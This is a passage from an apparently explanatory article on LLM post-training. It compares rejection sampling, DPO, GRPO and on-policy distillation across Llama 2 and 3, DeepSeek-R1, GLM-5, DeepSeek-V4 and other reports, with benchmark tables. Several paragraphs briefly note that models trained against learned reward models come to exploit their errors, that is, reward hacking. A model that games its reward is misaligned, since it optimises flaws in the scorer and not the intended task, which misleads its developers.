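In the main human evaluation, three raters compared model responses to each of about 4,000 helpfulness prompts. Against ChatGPT, the 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. The 34-billion-parameter model won more than 75% against Vicuna-33B and Falcon 40B, open models of similar size. Raters often disagreed when two models were close, as in the comparison with ChatGPT. The prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks.

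None of these results isolates the contribution of rejection sampling. The rival models had different pretraining and SFT data, so a win over Falcon may have little to do with how Meta used preferences. Comparing successive versions of Llama 2-Chat doesn't isolate it either, because each version had more human comparisons and newer reward models, later versions reused top-ranked responses from earlier ones, and the last stage added PPO. The smaller models also learned from a larger one, which could have improved them even without any ranking. A control trained on randomly selected responses would isolate the effect of the ranking.

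### Llama 3: selected answers for SFT, then DPO

For Llama 3, Meta replaced PPO with DPO and ran six rounds of the following cycle.

1. Annotators talked to the latest models and compared two answers at each turn, usually from two different models. They sometimes edited the better answer to improve it further.
2. The developers trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, leaving out pairs of similar quality.
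3. They drew candidates for the annotators' prompts and kept the one that the reward model scored highest.
4. They fine-tuned the pretrained model on these winners, together with other synthetic data and a small amount of human-written data.
5. They trained the resulting model with DPO, mainly on the newest comparisons.
6. They averaged the weights of models from runs with different data or settings. They did this for the reward model and the SFT model as well.

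Rejection sampling was one of several sources of SFT data. In the multilingual data, 18.8% of the examples were rejection-sampled answers, 44.2% were adapted from other language tasks, and 34.6% were translated reasoning problems. For code, the developers generated over 2.7 million synthetic examples by other methods, such as translating programs between programming languages.

After selecting the best candidate answers, the developers scored the data again and kept only examples that ranked in the top quarter by reward model score or received full marks from a Llama 3 model acting as a judge. The two measures often disagreed, and combining them found the most good examples in an internal test. The second measure was a sensible addition because ranking by quarter compares scores across prompts.

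The DPO pairs came from the annotators, so the losing candidates from step 3 were not used in either stage. The developers also added the SFT loss on the better answer to the DPO loss, with a weight of 0.2. This helped prevent the better answer from becoming less likely, which can happen with the DPO loss alone.

Meta's developers also tried PPO for Llama 3, but found that DPO needed less compute on large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Llama 3's preference training therefore had no online stage.

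### DeepSeek-R1: between two stages of reinforcement learning

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The researchers first trained a version called R1-Zero with GRPO alone, rewarding correct final answers. It became very good at mathematics and code. However, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions.

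DeepSeek-R1 went through four training stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a few thousand readable examples, reinforcement learning aimed mainly at reasoning, SFT on about 800,000 examples, and a second stage of reinforcement learning that included human preferences. Rejection sampling supplied much of the data for the third stage.

#### Reasoning data and chat data

About 600,000 of the 800,000 examples were reasoning problems. The researchers drew several answers to each from the model produced by the first reinforcement learning stage and kept only the correct ones. They checked some answers with rules and others by having DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, compare them with a reference solution. They also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. Because they judged answers by a fixed standard, a problem could contribute several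 answers or none.

For the other 200,000 or so examples, which covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, the researchers reused parts of DeepSeek-V3's SFT data and produced the rest by the same procedure used for that data. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote the answers to such prompts and human annotators checked them. For some tasks, R1's developers had DeepSeek-V3 add a chain of reasoning before the answer. They do not report drawing K answers to chat prompts and ranking them with a reward model, so R1 is not an example of best-of-K selection for chat.

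General chat prompts make up 22% of the training examples but only about 6% of the tokens, because their answers are short compared with long mathematical reasoning.

#### What each stage added

The researchers tested the model after every stage.

| Benchmark | First SFT | First reinforcement learning | SFT on selected and general data | Second reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
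| Aider-Polyglot (code) | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (chat) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 85.7 | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |

The third stage raised the code score by 19 points and the AlpacaEval score by 6, but lowered the Chinese exam score by more than 5. Guo and colleagues attribute the gains in code and chat to the general and software engineering data added in that stage, not to the selected reasoning examples.

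Most of the improvement in chat came from the last stage, which raised AlpacaEval by 25.5 points and ArenaHard by 16.7. It ran for 1,700 steps, but the researchers used preference rewards only in the final 400 because longer training against the reward model could lead to reward hacking. They had trained that reward model on 66,000 pairs that DeepSeek-V3 judged using ArenaHard's prompt format, so some of the gain on ArenaHard may reflect the similarity between the training and test judges.

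Even so, the size of the gain suggests that online training on preferences can greatly improve a model after SFT on selected data. It doesn't show that online training is better than rejection sampling for chat, since the developers did not use the same reward model to select chat answers for SFT.

Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Alibaba's larger Qwen3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B mirrored R1's recipe.

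### Published practice in 2026

*GLM-5* (2026) describes an open Chinese model whose developers used rejection sampling at a similar point in training, to prepare SFT data before a long series of online stages. They applied it to logic problems with verifiable answers, and to coding and agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. They kept agent runs that contained mistakes but excluded the faulty steps from the loss, so the model could learn to recover from errors without learning to make them.

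*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) more clearly describes rejection sampling fine-tuning between two reinforcement learning stages, although its model is meant for tasks in the physical world, not for chat. Its developers regard reinforcement learning as a resource-intensive way to extend reasoning to many kinds of question. They therefore drew four answers to each question from the policy trained in the first stage, selected reasoning from them, and retrained the original pretrained model on the result. The second stage started from that model. They favoured questions on which the retained answers agreed, which tends to remove lucky guesses but not errors that all the answers share.

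The table sets these two models beside R1.

| Model and data | Who generates | What scores the answers | What the developers keep | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | The policy after its first reinforcement learning stage | Rules, or DeepSeek-V3 with a reference answer | All correct and readable answers | GRPO on reasoning and preferences |
| DeepSeek-R1, general chat | Earlier DeepSeek chat models | Human annotators | Answers that pass the check | The same |
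| GLM-5, logic | Not stated | Verifiable answers | Not stated | Three reinforcement learning stages, then distillation |
| GLM-5, coding and agents | Probably expert models trained with reinforcement learning | Not stated | Runs with the faulty steps left out of the loss | The same |
| GLM-5, general chat | Not stated | Automatic and human filters, at least for role-play | Not stated | The same |
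| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | The policy after its first reinforcement learning stage | Partly the agreement between answers | Full reasoning with its answer | A second reinforcement learning stage |

Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0's developers state K, the number of answers sampled per prompt, while R1's developers say only that they sampled several. None of the rows describes Meta's procedure for Llama 2-Chat, in which a reward model trained on preferences ranked K answers to a chat prompt. These pipelines use rejection sampling mainly to pass on skills already learned through reinforcement learning, and they train on chat preferences in a later online stage.

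#### On-policy distillation

Some developers now use another method for part of this work. In on-policy distillation, the model in training writes an answer, and a stronger or more specialised teacher model gives its own probability for each token. In GLM-5's version, the token's weight in the update is

log(teacher's probability / current policy's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the policy gives it 0.1, the weight is 1.10 and the token becomes more likely. If the probabilities are reversed, the weight is −1.10. Unlike SFT on winners, distillation gives separate feedback on each token of an answer.

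One use of the method is to combine specialists. For DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, the company trained expert models for areas such as mathematics and code, drew answers from them, and used rejection sampling to choose SFT data for the final model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also starts from specialists, each trained with SFT and then GRPO, but merges more than ten of them through on-policy distillation. The loss is

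loss = Σ wᵢ · KL(π_θ ‖ πᵢ), summed over the teachers

where πᵢ is teacher i and wᵢ is its weight. Each term is a reverse KL. DeepSeek's developers compare probabilities over the whole vocabulary at each position, because estimates based only on the chosen token were noisy and often made training unstable. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that this extra information may matter more with many specialist teachers than with one. The developers don't explain how they selected the data for the specialists' initial SFT, so rejection sampling may still play a part there.

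Each of GLM-5's reinforcement learning stages could weaken what an earlier stage had taught, so its developers finish by distilling from the final models of those earlier stages to restore lost abilities. Llama 2-Chat's developers reused the best responses from earlier rounds of rejection sampling for a similar purpose.

Meta's practice has also changed. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes SFT on synthetic and human-written data, then on-policy distillation, then reinforcement learning with reward models, correctness checks and human feedback. The developers make only about one pass over each SFT dataset, partly to keep the model's answers varied for the later stages.

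#### What replaces the single reward model

The scorer has changed along with the order of the stages. DeepSeek-V4's developers no longer use a reward model that outputs a single learned score. For tasks without a checkable answer, the policy itself judges answers against written rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains both its judging and its writing. The developers report that this needs only a small set of human annotations. But a policy that judges its own answers may miss its own errors, which is a reason to test it with an outside judge.

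GLM-5's developers combine rules, trained reward models and language model judges to score answers in their general reinforcement learning stage. Rules are precise but cover few aspects of an answer. Trained reward models score more consistently than language model judges but are easier to exploit. The developers also include answers written by human experts, because they found that training only on model-generated answers tends to produce verbose and formulaic writing. Rejection sampling fine-tuning has the same weakness when it trains only on the model's own highest-scoring answers.

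Developers of a narrower model can avoid learned scorers entirely, an option few developers of general chat models have. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using a form of GRPO after SFT, only on prompts whose responses a program could check. This was partly because errors in a trained reward model could otherwise dominate the updates.

These reports cover only a few developers and differ in how much they disclose. They are not evidence about companies that keep their training methods private.

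### Choosing between rejection sampling, online training and both

Rejection sampling is usually the best starting point for a developer who has no software for online training, or whose hardware is scattered or available only part-time. For a developer who already has working online training software, RLOO or GRPO is normally better, since RLOO did at least as well as training only on the selected responses in the matched experiments.

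Slow scoring is another reason to use rejection sampling. DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because testing each program took so long that it held up training. Guo and colleagues name rejection sampling and asynchronous evaluation as two possible solutions for later versions. GLM-5's developers ran generation and training asynchronously for agent tasks. This keeps the hardware busy, but the answers can come from a slightly older version of the model, so the developers had to add corrections to keep training stable.

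The quality of the scorer matters more for how long to train than for whether to use rejection sampling or online training. With a dependable correctness check, a developer can run online training for thousands of steps, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. With a reward model trained on preferences, the chat model will eventually learn to exploit the reward model's errors under either method. This is a reason to keep preference training short, and R1's 400 steps are a useful precedent. If people agree with the reward model's choices only slightly more often than chance, collecting better comparisons is more useful than training with either method.

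Rejection sampling is preferable when people need to see the data before the model learns from it, for example in a product that gives medical information. Seeing the data helped Meta's developers in early rounds of work on Llama 3, when they found too many emoji, exclamation marks and apologies in their mostly model-generated examples and removed or rebalanced them before training.

Rejection sampling also suits developers who train a model in several sizes, because they can fine-tune the smaller models on the answers selected from the largest one. With online training, they have to generate new answers for each size.

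#### Using both in sequence

Running rejection sampling before online training is most useful when the policy rarely gives a good answer. Suppose it solves a type of problem 2% of the time. With 16 answers per prompt, GRPO gets no correct answer for 72% of prompts, and those prompts provide no training signal. If SFT on selected answers, perhaps from a stronger model, raises the success rate to 20%, that share falls to 3%.

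Developers can also use rejection sampling after reinforcement learning, which suits a policy that has learned a skill but expresses it badly or applies it too narrowly. They can sample answers from that policy, keep those that are correct and clear, and use them for supervised fine-tuning alongside data for other tasks. DeepSeek did this for R1, then ran another stage of online reinforcement learning.

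*WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on search, mathematics and chess with an online form of rejection sampling fine-tuning. The policy generates eight answers to each prompt in a batch, the developer runs SFT on those that pass a check, and the updated policy answers the next batch. The method keeps the simple SFT loss but requires software that can switch between generation and training.

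After one or two rounds, a developer can decide whether to add online training by having an independent judge compare the latest policy's best-of-K answers with its ordinary ones. If the best-of-K answers are clearly better but another round of SFT hardly improves the policy, the scorer is still useful, but SFT is not teaching the policy to match the selected answers. An online method that also learns from the losing answers is then worth trying. If the best-of-K answers are no better, online training with the same scorer is unlikely to help, and the developer needs a better scorer or a new source of answers.
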